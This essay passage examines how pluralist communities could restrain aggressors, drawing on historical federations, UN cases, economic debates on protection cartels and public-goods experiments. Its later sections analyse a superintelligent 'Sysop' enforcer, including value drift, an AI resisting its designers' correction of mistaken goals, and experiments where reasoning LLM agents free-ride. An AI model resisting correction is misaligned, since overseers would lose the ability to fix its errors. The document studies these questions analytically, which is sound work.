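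A ruler could turn this right to leave into an order to leave. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled his Protestant subjects, about 20,000 people, and gave those without property eight days to go. Protestant princes objected that this broke the treaty, but they did not stop it. Most of the exiles survived as a community because the King of Prussia wanted settlers and gave them land in the east. The exit right depends on having somewhere to go, and the king was not obliged to take them.

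Two imperial courts heard complaints against rulers, sometimes from the rulers' own subjects. The courts had no troops of their own and appointed neighbouring princes to carry out their judgments. This could work very well against minor rulers. Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg-Schwerin violated his nobles' privileges by taxing them, and used foreign troops to help him rule. The court in Vienna commissioned Hanover and Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel to enforce its orders, and in 1719 their troops drove him from power. In 1728 the court suspended him and appointed his brother to govern. In 1775 it removed the ruler of a much smaller territory, the Rhinegrave Karl Magnus, and Emperor Joseph II imprisoned him for fraud.

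Even the Mecklenburg case took years. The nobles had to wait until most of the Russian soldiers backing the duke had left, and Hanover then held several of his districts for decades as security for its expenses. Bavaria had similarly kept the city of Donauwörth after enforcing a judgment there in 1607. Neighbours may be more willing to punish a violator if they expect to keep some of its land, but that expectation also gives them a reason to find violations.

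In August 1756 Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony, another member of the Empire, and in January 1757 the Diet voted for armed action against him. At Rossbach that November, about 22,000 Prussians routed a French and imperial army nearly twice as large. Hanover and Brunswick, which had enforced the judgment against Mecklenburg, were now fighting on Prussia's side. Protestant princes also opposed formally outlawing Frederick, and the Diet never did so. The rule that stopped a religious majority from oppressing a minority also made it harder to act against a member of that minority.

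Saxony recovered its independence at the peace of 1763, mainly because Austria, Russia and France had fought Prussia for years. The Empire's courts contributed very little. Prussia kept Silesia, which it had seized from Austria in the 1740s. The outcome looks much like Niou and Ordeshook's weaker kind of stability, because the important states survived but did not all keep their territory.

The Empire's record is encouraging for people who mostly fear petty tyrants. Its courts could overrule a duke without the Empire having to create a central army, and for a long time its religious communities lived under rules that neither side could rewrite on its own. But enforcement relied on neighbours marching against the violator, so it worked only when he was weaker than they were.

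### Kuwait and Ukraine

The United Nations Security Council gives a modern comparison. Under the UN Charter, it can order economic sanctions or authorise force against an aggressor, but it relies on member states to supply troops. Nine of its fifteen members must support a resolution, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

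Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion that day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for this, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. A coalition of more than thirty countries then expelled the Iraqi army in about six weeks.

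Kuwait's army was tiny when Iraq invaded in 1990, so by military strength alone no coalition needed it. But Iraq and Kuwait together held roughly a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Iraqi troops had come within reach of Saudi Arabia's. Conquest would have made Iraq much richer, so other states had selfish reasons to reverse it. The United States supplied most of the troops, and its allies paid most of the cost. Because the strongest state led this coalition against a much weaker one, the war is a poor test of whether a coalition could restrain the strongest. When the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation from the UN Security Council, no outside state used force to stop it.

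Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 in March, but it cannot order anyone to act. In February 2025, the Council passed a resolution that called for a swift end to the war but did not name Russia as the aggressor or compel it to do anything.

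Abolishing the veto would not have been enough. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, and the states that wanted to help Ukraine were unwilling to fight Russia directly. Many of them instead supplied Ukraine with weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia. Their help did much to keep Ukraine independent during the first years of the war. Coalition enforcement therefore partly worked, since it made conquest harder, but it could not force Russia to leave. This suggests that in an archipelago, a single weapon capable of destroying every island could protect a violator even if the other islands had far more soldiers.

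### Experiments on punishing free riders

Behavioural experiments test the narrower question of whether people will pay to punish someone when nobody makes them. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had each person in a group of eight divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The shared resource gave good returns until the group put too much into it, as a fishery does until there are too many boats. When each person had 25 tokens per round and could neither talk nor punish, groups obtained only 21% of the greatest possible profit from the shared resource.

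| What the group could do | Share of the greatest possible profit | After subtracting the cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Punish without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use a system of fines the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then use fines the group had chosen to adopt | 93% | 90% |

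Participants had to pay a fee to fine someone. Fines alone made people worse off than doing nothing, partly because they were expensive and partly because some people used them for revenge. Agreements did much better, and agreements backed by fines did best. Members broke their agreements 4% of the time in groups that had chosen fines, compared with 42% in groups that had rejected them. Some of that difference may come from the kind of group that chooses fines, since the researchers did not assign the choice at random. But the high profits show that outsiders don't need to write or impose the rules.

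An archipelago also lets people move. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play 30 rounds in populations of twelve. Each round, players first chose between a community where members could reward and punish one another and one where they could not. They then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pool, which multiplied the contributions and shared them equally within the community. In the community with sanctions, members could spend one token to take three away from someone else.

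At first only about a third of the participants chose the community with sanctions. By the end more than 90% had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had. The other community emptied as its contributions collapsed. Many people who had contributed little before moving began contributing generously soon afterwards.

This is encouraging for an order built on exit, because people left a badly functioning community voluntarily. But free riders joined the cooperators because they could earn more there, even allowing for punishment. A powerful island that can take what it wants does not need to join anyone, and one that prevents exit will not lose its population this way.

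When individuals punish free riders themselves, the arrangement resembles coalition enforcement without a standing force. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Social Order*, compared it with paying in advance for something like a police force. Participants could contribute to a common project and either punish free riders themselves or pay into a punishment pool, which cost money even if everyone behaved. Most still came to prefer the pool, provided that it also punished people who contributed to the project but not to the pool. Without that penalty, the pool did not take over, because cooperators could save money by letting others pay for punishment.

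The experiment supports a common force with compulsory contributions, as long as the members can enforce them. It also complicates the case for informal coalitions, since people who could have punished one another directly chose a more centralised system.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents might one day conduct trade, monitoring or even punishment on behalf of communities, so researchers have begun running similar games with language models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) adapts the design with two communities. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and chooses whether to join the group with sanctions. Members of that group receive separate tokens for rewards and punishments, and spend one on each unit they assign. An agent counts as a free rider if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The paper finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to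 free-ride.

A newer experiment finds that punishment can affect AI agents differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had agents play a public goods game in which they could see one another's contributions and then pay to punish one another. In the human study used for comparison, adding punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, and no model size benefited.

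The agents did not retaliate either. In the human game, punished free riders retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. Among the agents, being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next (correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12). The lack of retaliation might make enforcement safer, but punishment did not make these agents cooperate more, so there was little to gain from it.

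AI systems may still be able to sustain a coalition. The 2025 experiment used models that newer ones have since replaced, and small games may reveal little about agents trained or instructed to uphold a common code. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that AI systems will behave like the people in the older experiments. Communities that planned to rely on AI agents for enforcement would have to test those agents together, including against one that kept breaking the rules.

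### From the laboratory to the archipelago

The human experiments give fairly strong evidence that small groups can agree on rules and pay to enforce them. They give much weaker evidence about restraining a powerful community, mainly because every fine was collected. When a participant paid to punish somebody, the experimenter deducted the fine, and the target could not refuse, hide the tokens or threaten violence. The groups in Ostrom and her colleagues' experiments chose and applied their own rules, but they relied on an outside authority that nobody could resist.

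Allowing even mild retaliation can change the result. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, let people spend money to punish anyone who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment. The strongest island in an archipelago could retaliate with an army, and it could attack the coalition's weakest member first.

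The participants in these experiments also had roughly equal power and could see each other's contributions, whereas islands can hide their weapons. Real communities have advantages that strangers in a laboratory lack, such as treaties, long memories and time to prepare a joint defence. Those advantages helped the Holy Roman Empire's princes remove a duke, but they were not enough at Rossbach.

The evidence supports relying on coalition enforcement mainly against violators that are clearly weaker than the neighbours willing to act. To restrain the strongest member, the coalition would have to prepare before the crisis, with forces that can fight together and penalties for members that stay out. It would also need a reason to defend communities with no military value. A rule that treats an attack on any island as an attack on all of them could provide that reason, but only if the larger islands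 believed that abandoning the smallest would put their own protection at risk.

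## Whether a successful coalition becomes a single authority

A coalition with trained joint forces and penalties for members that stay out already has much of what a government needs. Some critics therefore expect a successful coalition to become the authority it was supposed to make unnecessary. Economists have argued about this since the early 1990s, although about firms that sell protection, like the companies in Nozick's story, rather than about communities.

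### Cooperation and collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen began the argument in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). He calls protection a network industry, meaning that firms have to deal with their competitors to serve their own customers. A supermarket can ignore the one next door, but protection agencies need an agreed way to settle disputes because their customers will have disputes with other agencies' customers.

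Cowen thinks the same agreement makes a cartel possible. Cartels usually fail because a member secretly cuts its prices or a new firm undercuts them all. But a network can expel the price-cutter and refuse to admit the new firm, according to the summary of Cowen's argument in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993). Colluding agencies would also hold most of the weapons, so they could tax everyone and would in effect be a government. Similarly, a league of islands that could punish a member for invading its neighbour could punish another for teaching the wrong religion.

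David Friedman, an economist who favours a market in law, replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that agencies could settle disputes through separate contracts between pairs of firms. He argued that these contracts would not help agencies collude, just as a grocer's contracts with its suppliers do not help grocers fix prices. Powell and Stringham, who both took part in the wider debate, report this as his main point in their survey, *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (2009).

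Friedman also expected many agencies. In a passage from *The Machinery of Freedom* quoted by Econlib, he says that two or three agencies covering the United States might manage a conspiracy. With 10,000, if any group started acting like a government, its customers would hire someone else to protect them from it. He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000 than 3 because, judging by today's police forces, an agency with a million customers would be far too big to be efficient.

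Neither point transfers easily to communities. The efficient size of a police force does not determine how many islands there are, and a few large islands might hold most of the strength. Six islands would need only fifteen treaties to cover every pair, but a treaty between two islands does not help either one if the other attacks it. The victim needs third parties to defend it, so coalition enforcement requires the wider network that Friedman hoped agencies could avoid.

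In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen answered that the number of agencies matters less than the number of final arbitrators. Today's many police forces, for example, work within a common system of government. If there were too many agencies for one cartel, he expected several regional cartels, like "the Swiss confederacy" rather than a united Europe, and he thought these would gradually merge.

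He also questioned whether competition alone would put outlaw agencies out of business, since an agency that promised never to hand over guilty customers might attract many of them. He thought the network would make such agencies fail by attacking them or cutting them off, and that it could do the same to an honest agency that refused to join a cartel.

### Two kinds of agreement

Caplan and Stringham (2003) reply in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen treats two kinds of agreement as one. Some agreements enforce themselves because each party wants to keep them as long as the others do. Others, including most cartels, give each party a reason to cheat.

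Suppose two agencies, Able and Baker, can take their disputes to a court or fight over them. The payoffs are invented, and Able's comes first in each pair.

| | Baker uses the court | Baker fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Able uses the court** | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| **Able fights** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination game. If Able expects Baker to use the court, it does better by using the court too (10 rather than 4). If it expects Baker to fight, it does better by fighting. Once both are using the court, neither wants to stop, so nobody has to make them continue.

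Now suppose they can agree to keep their prices high.

| | Baker keeps prices high | Baker undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Able keeps prices high** | 12, 12 | 2, 16 |
| **Able undercuts** | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Able makes more by undercutting whether Baker keeps the agreement (16 instead of 12) or undercuts too (6 instead of 2). Baker is in the same position, so both undercut, although each would have made more if both had kept the agreement.

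Caplan had similarly distinguished between boycotting a thief, which protects the person who refuses to deal with him, and boycotting a firm for cutting its prices, which means giving up a good bargain to help the rest of the industry. A network might therefore be able to shut out criminals without being able to run a cartel. Powell and Stringham report that Caplan and Stringham point to nineteenth-century American banks, whose clearinghouses checked whether members were solvent but failed to fix interest rates. Credit card issuers similarly share a payment system but compete on service.

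The distinction is less helpful for communities. A thief threatens everyone who deals with him, but a powerful island may attack one neighbour and trade honestly with the others. Those others would lose by cutting it off, just as the uninjured buyer loses by joining the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model. An alliance that can persuade its members to accept that loss has already solved part of the problem that usually ruins cartels.

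Caplan also argues that networks vary in strength. A network is weak if its members rarely deal with one another, or if they could still do most of their business after leaving. It is stronger if it owns something that members need and can't supply themselves, as Visa does with its central computer. By this standard, a league of islands that shared only a court would be fairly weak, because an expelled island could still farm and trade at home. A common army would make the league much stronger, because expulsion would leave a small island undefended.

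### How newcomers change the argument

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that running a cartel takes more organisation than settling disputes. But they think settling disputes takes more organisation than the coordination game implies, because both agencies want peace but each wants it on its own terms. When people coordinate on which side of the road to drive on, by contrast, nobody cares which side it is as long as everyone chooses the same one.

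In their version, each agency can press its client's claim or back down. To fit this to the first table, suppose pressing a claim is worth 15 if the other side backs down, backing down is worth 5, and a fight is worth nothing to either. If an arbitrator decides who backs down and each agency wins half of its cases, both average the 10 in the table. The loser has a reason to obey, since a fight would leave it with nothing. But if Able ignored the arbitrator and pressed every claim, Baker would still do best by backing down, so Able would get 15 and Baker 5 every time. The result would be peaceful but unfair, and customers would gradually leave Baker for an agency that won.

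An arbitrator without force of its own has limited power to correct this. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) points out that the parties must be willing both to take part and to abide by the settlement. Suppose two islands dispute a fishing ground worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each island 10. The stronger island expects to gain 70 by fighting (0.8 × 100 − 10), so it will reject any settlement that gives it less, even if the whole fishing ground rightfully belongs to its neighbour.

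A working court also needs procedures for choosing members and arbitrators, making rules and expelling those who disobey. Cowen and Sutter argue that a network with these procedures can keep newcomers out by refusing to arbitrate with them. In their example, the established agencies vote not to admit a new agency called Young Guns, and each agrees to stand firm in any dispute between its customers and those of Young Guns. Young Guns must then either fight constantly or back down constantly, and it will lose customers either way.

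Able would have reasons not to make a separate deal with Young Guns, even if a deal would avoid the trouble. It could face expulsion, and its customers might leave if it backed down while other members did not. The other agencies could also help Able in a fight. Cheating would be easier to detect than secret price cuts because the network could watch the arbitrators, and it could stop hiring any who took the newcomer's cases.

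Suppose the two choices in the second table are now to refuse to deal with the newcomer or to make a separate deal with it, and these penalties cost an agency 8 if it alone makes a deal. Its payoff then falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the 12 it gets when both agencies refuse. If both make deals, nobody is left to punish them, so each still gets 6. Each agency now does best by making the same choice as the other. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, so under these conditions collusion against newcomers enforces itself in the same way as arbitration.

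The threat of expulsion can also pressure existing members. Cowen and Sutter imagine that one agency lets its customers use drugs while all the others enforce prohibition. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, the others can tell the permissive agency to ban drugs or leave.

A two-thirds majority of six islands is four. With the strengths used earlier (25, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 10), even the four weakest have a combined strength of 55, against 45 for the other two. Any four islands could therefore vote to expel the other two and would be stronger than them. A league with that voting rule could impose a way of life without creating a central government.

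Cowen and Sutter also cite the medieval merchant guilds. If a prince seized a foreign merchant's goods, other merchants would boycott the prince's city. As trade fell, each remaining merchant became more valuable to the prince, who could then credibly promise good treatment to any who returned. Guilds therefore threatened to expel members who accepted such offers. Once guilds had this power, many used it to limit competition.

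Their other example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges founded in the early twentieth century to make football less violent. It later restricted what colleges could give their athletes, and in 1952 it approved penalties for members that paid them. No rival association broke this cartel. American courts eventually did more than competition to break it, and since 2025 colleges have been able to pay athletes directly. An archipelago without an enforcer would have no such superior authority.

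### A new community without recognition

Suppose forty families leave a devout island because they no longer accept its religion, and settle on an empty island nearby. They ask to join the coalition, which would give them access to its court and a promise of defence. The devout island objects. Other members don't want to encourage their own dissidents, so the coalition says no.

Nobody has attacked these families or stopped them from leaving. But an exit right that includes founding a new community is of little use if the new community has no protection. Their old island could claim a debt from them, and no court would hear their side. If a pirate raided them, no member would have to help.

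The members would find it harder to agree to turn away one another's emigrants. Each would gain by quietly accepting a good engineer, so the agreement resembles the original prisoner's dilemma. The King of Prussia took in Salzburg's Protestants for much the same reason. Recognising forty poor families as a new community offers a member much less, and defending them might be expensive. People may therefore be able to move between established communities but not start their own.

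Vermont had this problem after its settlers declared independence in 1777. New York claimed the land, and Congress refused to admit Vermont for well over a decade, largely because New York objected. New York consented in return for $30,000, and Vermont joined the United States in 1791. Vermont had survived without recognition in the meantime, with its own government and militia, but forty families on a small island would be in a weaker position. The American constitution still forbids forming a new state out of an existing one without the existing state's consent.

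A coalition could reduce this danger by protecting every new community that met a few published conditions, without a vote on admission. It could also allow expulsion only for breaking the common rules. However, the same majority might later change these provisions, so they would help only if members were reluctant to change them.

### Public opinion as the limit

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) proposes a compromise in which private firms would make and enforce most laws, and a central government would only handle national defence and prevent the firms from forming a cartel. He agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers, but thinks even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off fully private law.

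One objection is that this government would not stay small. Hanson answers that public opinion roughly limits what governments do, and that a government would probably not expand visibly into areas where most people thought it had no business. If opinion always drifts towards wanting more intervention, even private agencies will turn into governments, because their customers will want them to. But if people judge an arrangement by comparing life under it with life elsewhere, a good experience of limited government might keep it limited.

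Leeson and Stringham use a similar point to defend anarchy in a reply to a different critic, which Powell and Stringham summarise. They argue that if a belief in limited government can restrain rulers, a belief in having no rulers could stop protection agencies from becoming rulers. Supporters of limited government therefore can't dismiss ideology as a safeguard, although the two beliefs may not be equally easy to sustain.

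An archipelago would have many publics with different values, and they would seldom agree on what an enforcer's new powers should be for. That could make those powers harder to expand. But if a coalition acted against one unpopular island, most of the others might not mind. Hanson's safeguard would work only if people objected to the misuse of power even against communities they disliked.

### The American and Swiss federations

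Between 1781 and 1789, the American states were a league under the Articles of Confederation. Each state had one vote in Congress, which could ask for money and soldiers but could not tax. The states paid well under half of what it asked for. Amending the Articles required every state to agree, so Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 was enough to block a tax on imports. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, Congress failed to raise an army in time. The state put down the revolt with a force that wealthy merchants helped fund.

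The Virginia Plan, proposed at the 1787 convention in Philadelphia, would have let the union use force against a state that failed in its duties. James Madison, who had helped shape the plan, asked the delegates to postpone that clause because he thought force against a state would look more like "a declaration of war" than a punishment. The delegates instead designed a government that could tax and prosecute individuals directly, so it would rarely need to coerce a whole state.

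The Americans replaced their league because it was too weak, which is almost the opposite of the process Cowen describes. But Rhode Island's case fits Cowen and Sutter's argument well. The Articles required unanimity, but the new constitution took effect among the states that ratified it, and Rhode Island stayed out. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island. Later that month, the state's convention voted 34 to 32 to join.

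Switzerland fits Cowen's prediction more closely. Under a treaty of 1815, its 22 cantons largely governed themselves and sent delegates to a common assembly, the Diet. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance, the Sonderbund, after armed volunteers from liberal cantons raided Lucerne. In 1847 a majority in the Diet ruled that the alliance violated the treaty and ordered it to disband. The seven refused, and that November an army of about 100,000 men from the other cantons defeated them in under four weeks, with roughly a hundred deaths.

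The winners then replaced the league with a federal state. Five of the seven defeated cantons rejected the constitution of 1848, but it applied to them anyway. It prohibited political alliances between cantons and banned the Jesuits, a Catholic order that Lucerne had invited to teach. The ban lasted until 1973. The coalition had enforced its rules, and its majority used the victory to impose a religious policy on the minority.

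The majority's power in the new state was limited, though. The state could not keep a standing army, and the cantons still ran their own schools and churches. The constitution also gave Swiss Christians the right to settle in any canton, which made leaving easier for most people. Swiss Jews did not gain that right until 1866.

These two cases show that a league can become a government, but not how often this happens, because both are famous for having done so. An earlier Swiss league lasted about five centuries, despite several wars between its members, until France invaded in 1798. The Holy Roman Empire also lasted a long time without becoming a centralised state. Cowen could reply that Europe has since consolidated, but much of that consolidation came through conquest, and his argument concerns cooperation.

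### When the answer depends on the definition

If the ban on aggression and on blocking exit counts as a self-enforcing code in Bostrom's broad sense, any coalition that enforced it reliably everywhere would be a singleton by definition. People who say pluralism needs a singleton would then be right, but they would not have shown that it needs a government, a common army or a machine in charge.

A narrower definition of government can just as easily make the opposite claim true. In *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes*, Caplan and Stringham (2010) describe medieval Europe, where royal, church, feudal and merchant law coexisted and none was automatically supreme. They say this system would not count as a government under most definitions, because nobody had a monopoly on force. *Contracts Without Government* similarly treats a monopoly on coercion as something only governments have. By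 that standard, a league of islands with separate armies would not be a government even if its members voted together to starve out every newcomer.

Cowen and his critics disagree about whether communities that can act together against an aggressor will also act together against newcomers and unpopular members. Deciding whether to call the coalition a singleton does not settle this practical question, which matters to the forty families either way.

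It also matters whether a community can refuse to take part. Suppose the coalition rules against the devout island, and a trading island thinks the ruling is wrong. If the trading island may abstain, it keeps the freedom to dissent that Kukathas wanted. But a coalition that hopes to restrain its strongest member may have to penalise members that abstain, and the trading island would then have to fight for a ruling it opposes. A coalition might limit such penalties to cases of invasion, which are usually easier to recognise, and let members abstain from disputes over exit. That would preserve more dissent but give less protection to people whose communities won't let them leave.

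## Whether a single enforcer would keep its original values

In March 2001, members of an online mailing list were arguing about the Sysop, a superintelligence Yudkowsky had imagined policing all of human space. Yudkowsky had challenged his critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients, or they might conspire against it. As the clients grew more numerous and capable, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever. Fehlinger asked what would happen if it mutated in some unforeseen way and needed a "mid-Eternity course correction".

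If the clients' combined computing power grew by 2% a year, for example, the Sysop's would have to double every 35 years to keep pace, or about 29 times in a thousand years. Its values could change each time it rebuilt itself.

Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop would keep its role only as long as it judged that to be the friendliest thing to do. If it came under enough pressure to break the arrangement, which he considered totally implausible, it would give up the role and remain friendly. People could then leave in a lifeboat without a Sysop.

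This explains what would happen if the job stopped being useful, but Fehlinger was asking what would happen if the Sysop itself changed. Yudkowsky assumes that friendliness survives whatever else goes wrong, because the superintelligence would rely on it to decide whether to step down. A Sysop whose values had shifted would judge its record by its new values and would probably see no reason to leave or to launch any lifeboats.

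### Four ways to drift

An enforcer can change by accident when it copies or modifies itself. The simplest case is a damaged file. A harder case to catch is an upgrade that makes the enforcer much better at predicting violence but also, as an untested side effect, slightly more willing to act on its predictions.

The mandate's wording can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose the common rules let any member leave her community, and a digital mind asks to leave. Her community sends a copy of her to the embassy and keeps the original. If the enforcer decides that every copy has its own right to exit, it has to inspect every computer that might be running one. If it decides that one departure is enough, a community can hold any digital mind captive by releasing a copy. The people who wrote the rule had islanders with one body each in mind, and they did not authorise either reading.

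Justin Corwin raised a related case in the 2001 discussion, asking whether the Sysop would stop him from simulating minds of roughly human intelligence for an experiment in which most of them would be hurt and all of them deleted. Yudkowsky asked in return whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a simulation himself and therefore had no rights of citizenship. That is a good reply, but it means the Sysop must protect minds that exist only inside somebody's experiment, so it must supervise those experiments too.

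An enforcer made of many parts can drift even if none of the parts changes. If 1% of its inspection units interpret coercion broadly, they will find more violations, and the enforcer may expand them faster than the rest. If they grow 5% a year faster, they will make up half of the enforcer after about 94 years. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar process among AI agents that learn from one another. One agent finds that it benefits from breaking a rule, others imitate it, and the violation gradually becomes the group's norm.

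An enforcer might also revise its values after careful thought. It could conclude that nobody raised on a closed island can meaningfully choose to stay, and that respect for exit therefore requires it to run every island's schools. Some philosophers would agree, and nothing would have malfunctioned, but this would still be drift if nobody had given the enforcer authority to make such revisions. Yudkowsky's safeguard requires the same ability to revise, since his superintelligence is supposed to reconsider the Sysop's role when circumstances change. It could then decide to expand that role instead of giving it up.

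### Reasons to expect stability

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason to think that a capable AI would resist changes to its values. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), he argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification, because they judge the likely results of any change by the goals they have now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. The agent would judge that outcome terrible by its present goals, so it has a reason to refuse the change and to check every upgrade for hidden effects. An enforcer that wanted only peace and open exits would guard those aims in the same way.

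Omohundro allows three exceptions. In two rather exotic ones, a system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, or might delete some of them to save space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, matters more for an enforcer. A system in conflict with others may benefit from giving itself a desire for retribution, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and letting its opponents see the change. Deterrence is a large part of an enforcer's job, so it might make this change. Its new desire for revenge on invaders might then make it slow to accept a surrender.

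The argument also shows only that a system would have a motive to keep its goals, not that it would be able to. A person can sincerely want to stay honest and still become dishonest over thirty years in politics. And the motive applies to whatever goals the system has, including mistaken ones. If the designers noticed in the third year that they had defined coercion badly, the enforcer might resist the correction as firmly as it would resist sabotage.

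In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider whether an AI would be able to preserve its goals. If the goals were stored in a file separate from the rest of the AI's thinking, keeping them intact would be an ordinary data storage problem. With three copies of the file, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point in the file, a majority vote would be wrong there about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it would be wrong about once in 100 million.

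If an AI's goals are instead inseparable from everything else it has learned, learning almost anything could alter them. For this case, Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing complete minds. When a hard question comes up, the institution can start an unchanged copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for its judgment. Newer systems can check one another's work, and the institution can reset any that seem to have changed. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it could defend itself against outside threats. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it would be good, since a tyrant could use the same methods.

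These safeguards work better against some kinds of drift than others. Error correction repairs damaged files very well. Consulting the original should slow gradual reinterpretation, because the original has not absorbed generations of precedent. But the original never considered a woman who leaves and stays at the same time, so it would have to work out a new answer. Someone would also have to brief it on perhaps five thousand years of history, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. Majority votes help only if the voters fail independently, and a thousand copies of the same mind would agree on the same mistake because they share the same blind spots.

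To keep the enforcer's values from drifting as it reflects, the designers would have to forbid it to act on its new conclusions, including the correct ones. Anders Sandberg wrote "Stable states are dead states" in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), objecting to the whole search for a permanent arrangement.

### How small the yearly risk must be

Even a small yearly risk that an enforcer will drift from its original values becomes large over the time a permanent enforcer is meant to last. If the chance of drift is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of no drift in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

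| Yearly risk of drift | No drift after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For an enforcer to have a 90% chance of keeping its original values for 10,000 years, its yearly risk of drifting has to be about 1 in 95,000. Nobody could confirm a risk that low by watching the enforcer for a few decades, because even if the true risk were a hundred times higher, it would still have about a 95% chance of going its first fifty years without drifting.

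Jeff Bone (2001) made a similar point about people in *Re: Sysop yet again*, from another of these debates. He cited an actuary's estimate that humans who never aged, fell ill or suffered deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them.

The table uses a constant risk, which is probably too pessimistic for an enforcer that learns from its mistakes. If the yearly risk began at 0.1% and halved every century, the risks would add up to a finite total, and the chance of never drifting would be about 82%. Repairs could also lower the risk. If checks against stored copies caught and reversed 99 of every 100 changes, a 0.1% risk would in effect become 0.001%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years would rise from almost nothing to 90%. However, Fehlinger's point is a reason to think the risk might grow instead, since the enforcer would be rebuilding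 itself into something more complicated every few decades.

### Mandates that changed in human hands

The constitution that took effect in the United States in 1789 lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1918 the Supreme Court held that this power did not allow Congress to ban the shipment between states of goods made with child labour. By 1942 the Court read the same power to cover crops that a farmer used on his own farm. Roscoe Filburn of Ohio had a federal allotment of about 11 acres of wheat but sowed 23, and used much of the crop on his farm as feed, flour and seed. He objected when the government fined him for the excess. In *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court ruled against him unanimously, reasoning that although his wheat alone made no noticeable difference to the national market, the wheat of many farmers doing the same would make a large one.

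An enforcer could apply this reasoning to almost anything. One father who refuses to speak to a daughter who is thinking of leaving has no effect on other islands, but thousands of such fathers affect how many people move between islands. An official could therefore use the exit right, as written, to justify supervising family conversations.

Whether the American case is drift depends on what counts as authorisation. Nobody amended the commerce clause, but voters had elected Franklin Roosevelt three times by then, and he had appointed most of the justices. Many people are also glad of the result. In 1964 the Court used the same reasoning to uphold a ban on racial segregation in restaurants. The change was not entirely in one direction, either. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with commerce.

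The Ottoman Empire's rulers changed their aims more openly. For centuries, Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews in the empire had largely run their own schools, charities and courts for family matters, although they paid a special tax and ranked below Muslims in law. Historians doubt that these arrangements were as uniform as later officials described them. An 1839 edict promised all subjects security of life and property. Another in 1856 promised equality regardless of religion and required the communities to review their privileges and submit reforms for the government's approval. Within about a decade, all three had new written regulations, which generally shifted power from the clergy to laymen. Meanwhile, the state built up its own courts and schools, and an 1869 law defined a common Ottoman nationality.

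The sultan had authorised these changes without the consent of the communities whose autonomy he was redefining. People who disliked being governed by their bishops or rabbis often gained from the reforms. The state had moved from protecting communities towards protecting individuals, which is roughly the difference between Kukathas's Federation of Liberty and his Union. An enforcer could make the same move for equally good reasons, and a devout island would lose its self-government through a series of improvements. The Ottoman communities could still resist to some extent. In 1890, Orthodox leaders closed churches to protest against further restrictions, and the government gave way on most of them.

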